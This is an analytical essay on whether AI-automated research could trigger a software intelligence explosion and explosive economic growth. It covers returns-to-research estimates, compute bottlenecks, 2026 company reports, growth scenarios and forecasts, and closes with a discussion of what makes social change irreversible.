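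Paper counts miss a lot of relevant research. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", a way of passing information past some layers of a network, which came largely from computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on spending and staff at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the software became about three times as efficient each year. They weighted computing at two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of the budget. These figures give a ratio of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

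This measure leaves out university research, which OpenAI also draws on. University staff and computing have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise the ratio. The average for software efficiency assumes steady progress, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. If software had become 3.2 times as efficient each year instead of three times, the ratio would be just above 1.

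A Cambridge working paper by Chan and colleagues, published in September 2026, uses central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so the ratio λ/β is about 1.39. It also cites an estimate of the ratio with a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* fits a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to this range and calculates a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. That percentage depends on the choice of curve as well as the data.

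A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling research effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, whereas λ in Jones's equation is normally 1 or less because researchers duplicate work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio of λ to β would make β about 0.72 and λ − β about 0.28. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, the equation then reaches infinity after about 26 months instead of 19. These versions can't be distinguished from growth rates alone, which determine only the ratio.

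In most of these models, better software makes AI systems more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord considers this a lower limit on what could happen, since AI developers can also choose to make their systems smarter. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether leaving out intelligence makes the estimates too low or too high. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would contribute little to research, and a more intelligent system might be worth far more than its use of computing power suggests. But intelligence may have improved much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring output by intelligence would lower the estimated returns.

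Improvements in one field can also help research in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose results feed into each other, with higher output also paying for more research. If software and chip design each have only 70% of the feedback needed to speed up alone, and each gains another 40% from progress in the other, the two together pass the threshold. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. This makes a ratio slightly below 1 in software less reassuring, although the simulation assumes full automation of software research.

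### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI researchers need computing power to test new ways of training models. A company with a million machine researchers but no additional chips might find most of them waiting to run experiments. The shortage of computing power would then limit the pace of research.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill first consider a standard formula in which research effort is

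$$F = K^{2/3}L^{1/3}$$

Here *K* is the computing power available for experiments and *L* is research labour. If *K* stays fixed, eight times as many researchers produce only twice the effort. This divides the ratio λ/β by three, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. The central value falls from 1.39 to 0.46, and the top of the 0.73 to 2.09 range falls to 0.70. On these estimates, better software alone could not keep progress speeding up.

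Economists often use a stricter formula, in which a shortage of one input eventually stops the other from helping at all:

$$F = \left(\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When ρ is negative and *K* stays at 1, *L* to the power ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit, so *F* can never exceed 2 to the power −1/ρ. At ρ = −0.2 the limit is 2⁵, or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure, a 30-fold speed-up from an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. The limit is very sensitive to ρ, rising from 4 at ρ = −0.5 to 1,024 at ρ = −0.1. Epoch AI, which made the bottleneck argument, knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

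Even with a speedup limit of 30, progress could be dramatic, since a year's work would take about twelve days. Progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find. If λ and β are both 1 and research immediately reaches 32 times its former speed, software becomes 32 times as efficient before its growth rate falls back to where it started. This could be one of the fastest periods of progress in the history of computing, though far short of an endless acceleration.

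Better software may also ease the bottleneck. If an improved training method needs half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. If this holds for every experiment, effective computing grows in step with *A*, and the penalty in the first formula disappears. The penalty remains if researchers must test a new method on the largest models before they can trust it, because such a test uses much of the available chips however efficient the software is. Much therefore depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones, which Ho and Whitfill propose testing directly. They also suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets to compare how much they discover, and measuring how much apparent software progress comes from better training data.

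Buying more chips would remove some of the limit, but experiments would still take time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. In Jones's equation, however, enough researchers can make any amount of progress in any length of time.

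Trammell therefore also models the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. Examples include software that coordinates a team of AI agents and an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at once. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, progress still explodes but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it rise forever. In Trammell's model, a ratio above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, though a ratio below 1 still rules one out when other inputs are fixed.

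Machine researchers have some advantages over people because they can start with the same knowledge, share their records immediately and join a project without training. They could also get better at choosing experiments, and so need fewer of them. Trammell expects a large one-time gain in coordination when machines replace people, but sees no reason to think the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time would become infinite. At present, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a small human team.

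Some steps will always have to wait for others. In 2025, Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that shorten their own training runs, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. That would rule out infinite growth without stopping progress from speeding up. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, improvements reach the AI workforce after a fixed delay of three months. With the working paper's values for λ and β, the logarithm of capability then doubles about every six months. Capability would pass any finite threshold if returns stayed as high as assumed.

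### What AI companies saw in 2026

AI systems were already doing part of the research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, described them as increasingly integral to the work of leading AI companies. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that engineers and researchers were handing over larger and more important pieces of their work. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to company figures quoted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. This figure measures running time, which may include many failed attempts. OpenAI said that growing computing power made the agents' effect hard to isolate and that people still had to steer the work.

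Estimates of how much time AI saves vary widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected several in 2026. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey of Anthropic staff, the average answer was a factor of four. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a factor of 1.7 for all AI research labour. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, settled on a factor of two for coding.

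Faster coding speeds up research by less than these numbers suggest. If programming takes a third of a researcher's time, doubling its speed saves a sixth of the total, so the researcher works 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks further because research also depends on computing power. With the weights in Ho and Whitfill's first formula, making all research labour 1.7 times as productive raises total research effort by only 19%.

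A gain of this size would be easy to miss, which helps explain why reports from the end of the year conflict. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, though one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

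But in an interview a few weeks later, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). AI could have contributed a lot to those gains without making the overall trend steeper, especially if other sources of progress were getting harder to exploit. The October report is the stronger evidence about speed because it compares progress with an earlier trend.

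The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company. Its forecasters gave this as their main reason for moving their predicted dates earlier. All of them now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially.

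The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, partly because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters following new evidence would be expected to make such changes, but the changes also show how much the dates depend on AI's effect on the speed of research, which is hard to measure.

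Neither company's experience settles whether λ exceeds β. A laboratory that works 1.2 times as fast because of AI could keep that pace for years without speeding up again. Doubling times that kept getting shorter, after allowing for growth in staff and chips, would be evidence for the feedback loop. But a steady trend today is weak evidence of what would happen once people were no longer needed to steer most of the work, since partial automation leaves the human part as a bottleneck.

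### How early anyone could tell

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* examines how soon after the loop begins, if it does, an observer could distinguish it from steady exponential growth. In its model, progress comes as separate ideas that arrive at random times, and each idea multiplies capability by the same factor. During an explosion, each idea also makes the next one arrive slightly sooner on average. The model assumes the best case for the observer, who sees each idea as it arrives and knows both how fast ideas came at the start and exactly how much each would speed up the next.

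The observer looks at a fixed number of ideas and then decides once, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever answer is true. When each idea adds only a little speed, the number of ideas needed is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{3.19}{\ell^{2/3}}, \qquad \ell = (\lambda-\beta)\ln(1+h)$$

where *h* is the size of an idea, so *h* = 0.01 means a 1% improvement. One early gap between ideas reveals almost nothing because chance can easily make it long or short. Later gaps reveal more, since the expected difference from steady growth keeps widening. The table uses λ − β = 0.39 and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

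| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the explosion | 90% range for the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

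The observer gets more warning when progress comes in smaller ideas. Making each idea ten times smaller raises the number needed to decide by less than a factor of five, while the ideas arrive about ten times as often. If progress instead comes in doublings, the average wait between them will have fallen from 4.5 months to 12 days by the time the observer can decide. Here, "explosion" means the date at which capability becomes infinite in the model, so any real threshold would come earlier and leave less time.

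Actual observers see model releases, test scores and research papers, often late. They also don't know the exact starting pace, and this uncertainty might raise the number of ideas needed by about 60%. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough to detect it reliably. Someone inside an AI company might do better than the table by using information that the model leaves out, such as how much of the work still involves people.

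Detecting the acceleration would still not give a precise date. With doubling-sized ideas and known values for λ and β, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. As doublings get shorter, the range narrows in months but not as a proportion of the time left. Work on a safeguard that takes a year to put in place would have to start while the doubling time was at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of finishing in time. In the table's example, the doubling time is already below that at the start, at 4.5 months.

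## Whether faster research would carry the whole economy past a threshold

Faster AI research produces better software first. For total output to grow by 10% or 30% a year, that software also has to change how people build houses, move freight and care for patients, because most spending goes to things other than software. Economists who agree that AI is improving very fast still disagree about how much that would speed up growth in the whole economy.

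### The case for explosive growth

In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gave three arguments that advanced AI could push growth in gross world product above 30% a year before 2100. One is that AI could restore the feedback loop in which more output leads to more ideas, which in turn raise output, with machine researchers taking the place of a growing population.

Another argument concerns machines of every kind. In a standard textbook model, output *Y* depends on technology *A*, capital *K* (machines, buildings and software) and labour *L*:

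$$Y = A K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

With α at 0.4, roughly capital's share of US income, 10% more machines and the same number of workers produce only 3.9% more output. Each round of investment therefore adds less than the last. If machines could do all the work, *Y* would equal *AK*, and 10% more machines would produce 10% more output. An economy that invests a share *s* of its output, and loses a share δ of its capital to wear each year, would then grow at the rate

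$$g = sA - \delta$$

Full automation does not by itself bring explosive growth. US capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, so *A*, the yearly output per dollar of capital, is about 0.29. With that *A*, a fully automated economy that invests a quarter of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year would grow 2.1% a year. To grow 30% a year, it would need an *A* of 1.4, almost five times as high. Better technology can raise *A*, and automated research could keep raising it.

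Davidson's remaining argument starts from our ignorance of why growth sped up. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then a few hundred to reach 3%. Even someone who distrusts every explanation of that record should hesitate to rule out another tenfold rise, because 120 years of steady growth in the richest countries is short by comparison.

The report also lists objections. Growth of 30% is far outside anything yet observed, some of the models that predict it also predict infinite output, research has diminishing returns, and a few tasks that machines cannot do might hold back all the rest. Davidson looked at a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. He gave this limited weight because the experts saw only twentieth-century growth rates and the questions did not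 cover extreme outcomes. He concluded that explosive growth was "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation was plausible too.

The objection that no part of the economy was growing explosively is now less convincing. The newsletter Import AI describes an estimate by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada that the US "AI economy" is growing by 2,000% a year. That growth is hard to find in national output, though. The objection about tasks that machines cannot do has held up better, and most of the current disagreement is about it.

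### When one task becomes free

Suppose a firm inspects houses. Every inspection needs one visit and one written report, and each takes half of an inspector's time. AI then makes the writing *x* times as fast, and the inspectors spend the time they save on more visits. The firm's output, starting from 1, becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2x}+\frac12} = \frac{2x}{1+x}$$

When writing is ten times as fast, the firm completes 1.82 times as many inspections. When writing takes no time, it completes twice as many, which is the most that faster writing can achieve. If writing speed doubles every year, the firm's output grows by 33% in the first year, then by 20%, 11%, 6% and 3% in the next four. By the fifth year the firm is growing no faster than an ordinary economy, even though writing speed is still doubling.

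Customers might instead accept a longer report in place of a visit. Economists measure how readily one thing replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when tasks must come in fixed proportions, as they do for the inspectors. If workers can move freely between two tasks that start with equal shares of spending, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac12x^{\sigma-1}+\tfrac12\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

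| Speed of the automated task | Output if σ = 0 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 3.3 | 50.5 |
| 1 million times | 2.00 | 4.0 | about 500,000 |
| Free | 2 | 4 | no limit |

Output has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. If the slow task starts with a share *u* of spending, output can grow to at most (1/*u*)^(1/(1 − σ)) times its starting level. With equal shares and σ at 0.9, output could still rise 1,024-fold, so the ceiling would not matter for a long time.

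Growth can also pass a threshold in a single year even if output has a ceiling. If the inspectors' writing is fully automated within two years, the firm doubles its output by growing 41% a year. If the same change takes twenty years, it grows 3.5% a year. Automating half the work can therefore produce a short burst of explosive growth or almost no visible change, depending on how fast it happens.

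Machines keep taking over new tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, showed that the economy can then grow steadily even as automation becomes nearly complete. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of spending. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, which offsets the spending that newly automated tasks add. Capital's share of income can therefore settle well below 100%. When AI automates research as well, the same effect can prevent explosive growth, because the research tasks left to people limit how fast research as a whole can advance.

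In the fixed-proportions case, if automated tasks are free and workers move into the share *u* of tasks that remains, output is 1/*u*, so it grows only as fast as that share shrinks. In slides for a January 2026 talk, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated that about 2% of the remaining tasks have been automated each year, which implies growth of about 2% a year. Growth of 30% would require automating 23% of the remaining tasks every year. The 2% estimate is rough. Jones and Tonetti made it with ChatGPT's research tool and called it a "heroic measurement".

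*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats tasks as "weak links", so the slowest ones limit the whole economy. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the paper's projections include output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. Coey traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to these bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where everything improves at the pace of Moore's law, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

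Speed also explains why growth can be explosive even in a model with bottlenecks. In the simulations reported in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50–70%. The tasks left to people still limit output, but the economy grows very fast while AI takes over the others.

### Nordhaus's tests and later data

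Nordhaus built his tests around whether information can easily replace other things, which is partly an empirical question. His central result is that growth rises, perhaps very rapidly, if information is an elastic substitute for everything else (σ above 1) in either consumption or production. Growth without bound requires elastic substitution in production. If substitution is inelastic in both, better computers eventually stop mattering to the economy.

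Nordhaus tested consumption using US data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012. If substitution were elastic, people would spend a growing share of their budgets on the goods whose prices fell fastest. He found that the share shrank instead, because people bought more of these goods but not enough to offset the lower prices. His earlier study of US industries had found a similar tendency, though it was only marginally significant. He concluded from this evidence and his tests on production that the singularity was "not near", a judgement he first published in 2015 and then in a journal in 2021.

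Data since then show no clear break. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual figures show that US output grew by 2.8% in 2024 and a little over 2% in 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour worked grew by 2% to 3% in each year, compared with an average of about 2.1% since 1947. Capital's share of income should also be climbing if machines were readily replacing people, but it rose by only four or five percentage points in the four decades after 1980.

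Output and productivity are both imperfect measures of AI's effect on the economy. Messer (2026) points out in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that building data centres counts as investment and raises output before anyone has become more productive. Productivity figures may understate AI's effect, because companies that adopt a new technology first spend time and money on reorganising. Statisticians mostly do not count this as output, so measured productivity can dip before it rises.

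A more basic limit is that the tests cover only computers that worked alongside people. A household that buys a cheaper phone still needs a plumber, which is why spending shifted towards services. If a machine could do the plumber's job, the price of plumbing would fall too. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that cheap information alone does not transform an economy, but weaker evidence about machines that can do most jobs.

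### What it would take to reach 15% by 2030

The most detailed recent scenarios are in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), written by Anthropic economists and their co-authors. Charles Jones also worked on the weak-links paper and the earlier study with Aghion. Korinek, Jones and colleagues divide the US economy into tasks and calculate output under different assumptions about AI. They set σ at 0.5 and assume that AI affects only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs.

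| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is used on them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
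| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the substantial scenario, growth would exceed the 4.7% reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. The growth figures are changes in logarithms, so 15.4% is about 16.6% in ordinary year-on-year terms. One year of such growth would settle the August wager in MacAskill's favour.

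The extreme scenario requires AI's share of all work to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years. Korinek and his co-authors start from estimates that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and did a tenth of the work on them, or 1.4% of all work. The scenario also requires that AI create no new tasks for people and that investors supply a capital stock 56% larger than it would otherwise be. Output in 2030 is 43% above the path without AI if capital responds without limit to higher returns, but only 21% above it if capital responds less readily.

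Faster research contributes almost nothing to these results. In the model, the research budget in any given year is the same share of output with or without AI, so output that is a third higher pays for a third more research. The extra research takes decades to have its full effect, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. The economists say this is probably a lower bound, because they assume how fast AI improves and leave out any feedback from research to AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion web page, says the extreme scenario would probably need AI systems that improve their successors.

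High growth in 2030 comes from AI taking over a large amount of cognitive work at once, which can run out as a source of growth. Cognitive jobs make up 62.4% of US employment. If all their work became free and physical work got no faster, *u* would be 0.376 and σ would be 0.5 in the formula for the ceiling, and output could rise about sevenfold, given enough time to build the necessary capital. A sevenfold rise is 14% a year over fifteen years, but less than 7% a year over thirty. Robots that did physical work could raise this ceiling, but the scenarios don't include them.

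In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly and could vastly boost US* (2026) described this as a forecast from an internal company model and quoted Clark as saying that it "sounds very outlandish". The figure matches the $44.4 trillion on Anthropic's page for the extreme scenario. Without AI, the same model gives about $33.5 trillion.

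Korinek and his co-authors say their scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities, so the $44 trillion is what follows from a set of assumptions. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technology. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, Clark had earlier predicted growth of 3–5% and stressed how slowly the physical world changes.

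Clark also said in Bangkok that there was growing evidence for a technological singularity. According to *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, he meant AI developing too fast for people to control. This claim and the one about output could each come true without the other.

### Why Moll and Imas expect 4–5%

In the same month as the scenarios, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argued in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, even though they think an explosion in what AI can do is already under way. Moll is also one of the two people who bet against MacAskill.

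They were answering much higher forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the coming decade could bring 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but Douglas gives no doubling time in the words they quote. Two doublings over the decade would need only 15% a year.

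Moll and Imas suggest thinking about levels before growth rates. For people to be twice as rich in fifteen years, growth would have to be 4.7% a year, which already feels like a lot. At 16.6%, they would be ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. This shows how large a claim a double-digit rate is. It is weaker as an argument against such growth, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from ordinary growth. Few people in 1980 would have guessed how much China's economy would grow over the next thirty years.

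Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

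The assumption about spending is the hardest to defend. People may want human nurses, teachers and musicians even when machines are cheaper, and some jobs are too messy to automate soon. Land, energy and minerals stay scarce however good software becomes. As everything else gets cheaper, these things take up more of people's budgets, and overall growth slows towards the rate at which they grow. Nordhaus found this pattern in the twentieth century. The best reply is that capable robots would leave fewer things that only people can do, but a preference for human company would remain.

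Fast automation is necessary. Korinek, who heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, points out in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that AI nobody uses has no economic impact. But automation may not have to cover the whole economy. In the extreme scenario, AI does only 30% of all work, and growth still exceeds 15%. In Epoch AI's simulations, growth also reaches 20% with 30% of tasks automated.

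The extreme scenario gives some support to the worry about too few buyers. In it, total income from work is about the same as it would be without AI, and almost all the gain goes to owners of capital. If those owners neither spent nor invested it, companies would have no reason to produce more. But investment also counts as output, so an economy building chips, factories and power stations could grow very fast while households bought little more than before. The scenarios leave out swings in demand, so they cannot show whether a lack of buyers would hold back growth.

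Cyberattacks are the least convincing obstacle to a run of fast growth. An attack that destroyed 5% of a year's output would lower growth that year, but recovery would raise it the next. If an economy would otherwise grow at 15% a year, attacks could hold it to 10% every year only if the damage increased each year by more than 4% of output.

Double-digit growth may also be possible without explosive research. The extreme scenario reaches it with hardly any extra ideas, although it assumes rapid improvement in AI. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* likewise argues that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Research matters more for keeping growth high after AI has taken over the work it can do.

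The claim that all five assumptions must hold is therefore too strong. Moll and Imas have a better case against a decade of growth above 10% than against a single year of it, because a rapid wave of office automation would be enough for one year, but a decade would require machines to keep taking over tasks that are harder to automate.

### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts are closer to the view of Moll and Imas than to that of the AI developers. Cunningham's (2025) compendium includes a 2023 estimate from Goldman Sachs that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, and one from McKinsey of 0.1 to 0.6 points. In a RAND simulation, annual growth is higher with AI that can replace workers completely than with AI that only assists them, by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. RAND offers this as an upper bound on the benefits because the simulation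 assumes that safe and fully autonomous AI exists.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median forecast for US growth by 2030 was 2.5% a year among economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public alike. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. The economists surveyed gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance and thought growth could rise a great deal if it happened.

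The survey sampled 401 members of the public but only 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, and 38 forecasters (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). It closed in February 2026, so the responses predate most of that year's advances in AI.

People's answers also depend on what they are asked. For the Anthropic scenarios, pollsters asked US adults in August what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. Korinek and his co-authors fed the answers of 3,259 people into their model. The median result was growth of 5.3% a year, about twice what the public had predicted directly in the earlier survey. For a quarter of the respondents, the result was about 10% or more. Part of the gap may come from the six months between the surveys or from the model itself, but people may hold beliefs about AI that imply much faster growth than they would predict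 if asked about growth directly.

Experts who have studied the same arguments can still disagree widely. In the Asterisk debate, Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth after AI automates the vast majority of tasks at 65%, and the economist Matt Clancy put it at 10–20%. Clancy pointed out that ten years of 20% growth would equal about ninety years of progress at the twentieth-century pace.

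Many of the lower forecasts assume that people will take time to change how they work. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about 80% of each group in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. The institute's analysts pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to have their full effect on productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, and the time needed to build data centres.

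If such delays continue, how soon AI affects output will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, even if its abilities improve rapidly. Some of the delay comes from the time it takes to see results. A hospital that reorganises its wards around AI may wait years to learn whether patients are better off, whereas a computer can check a proof in minutes.

Past delays are a reasonable guide to how hospitals, courts and building firms will behave, but a poorer guide to new companies that use AI from the start and have nothing to reorganise, or to AI agents that can help with the reorganising. The three Anthropic scenarios barely differ before 2028, so growth figures will not soon show which one the economy is following. The share of work done with AI should give an earlier sign. For the extreme scenario, that share would have to more than double every year from 1.4% in mid-2026.

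## What it means for a social change to be irreversible

If world output grew by 30% a year for several years, whether society could then go back would depend on what going back involves. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working can never have that afternoon again. By that standard, a decade of stagnation is as irreversible as a decade of explosive growth, so a useful definition has to be narrower.

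Many researchers use the word "irreversible" without defining it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of irreversibility or its opposite, and about three-quarters gave no definition. Kurzweil doesn't define "irreversibly" either. Writers on the singularity conflate four kinds of irreversibility with each other and with a fifth situation, in which nobody could foresee what was coming. In the four kinds, respectively, return is impossible, return would take too much money or effort, the new state outlasts its cause, and people have lost the means or the will to choose otherwise.

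### When return is impossible or too expensive

A change is physically irreversible if nothing anyone could do, however much they spent, would restore the earlier state. Extinction is the standard example, though OECD's *Quasi-option value* allows that people may one day recreate extinct species. Few social changes that are called irreversible meet this standard. A parliament can pass an old law again, for example. The loss of a text does meet the standard once the last copy has burned and everyone who knew it has died.

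A change is prohibitively expensive to reverse if reversal is possible but costs more than the people who could order it would pay. Specialists in nuclear disarmament need this definition because knowledge of how to make the weapons will survive any treaty. A 2011 study by VERTIC, a treaty verification group, defined irreversibility as "the costs and difficulty of reversal", according to a background paper from Wilton Park (2023), a British centre for diplomatic conferences. The University of York describes the study's approach as a spectrum based on the time, cost and difficulty of rearming. A country that only dismantles its warheads could rearm sooner than one that also closes its fuel plants.

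This kind of irreversibility can disappear when the cost of reversal falls or people become willing to pay more for it. Fast growth can make reversal affordable. Suppose a restoration would cost half of a year's output today. If output grows 30% a year for ten years and the price of the restoration does not rise, it would then cost less than 4% of a year's output.

### A new state that outlasts its cause

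Hysteresis means that removing the cause of a change does not bring back the earlier state. Suppose roadworks stop a village bus for a year and most passengers buy cars. When the road reopens, too few passengers return for the bus to keep running, although a temporary subsidy might bring them back.

A one-line equation has the same property:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = h + x - x^3$$

Here *x* is the state of society, with the old way of life near −1 and the new one near 1, and *h* is an outside push towards the new one. The term *x* represents positive feedback, since people who have already changed lead others to change, and −*x*³ limits the change. With no push, society can rest at −1, 0 or 1, but only −1 and 1 are stable, because the slightest disturbance moves it away from 0. The table shows where society settles as the push slowly rises from −0.4 to 0.4 and then falls again.

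| Push *h* | State while the push is rising | State while the push is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The old state disappears when the push passes 0.385, and society jumps to the new one. Removing the push leaves society in the new state, at 1. Returning to the old state takes a push in the opposite direction, past −0.385.

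The push also has to last long enough. A push of 1 takes about 1.4 units of time to move society from −1 past the midpoint. If it stops after one unit, society slides back to where it began. In this model, a short boom could therefore have no lasting effect, while a slightly longer one of the same strength would change society permanently.

Whether the new state is permanent depends on whether anyone can apply the opposite push. If *h* is a subsidy that a government can withdraw but cannot turn into a tax, *h* never falls below zero and society never returns to its earlier state. Some of the ecological diagrams that Buhr and colleagues describe show this as a stronger form of hysteresis, in which no backward shift is possible.

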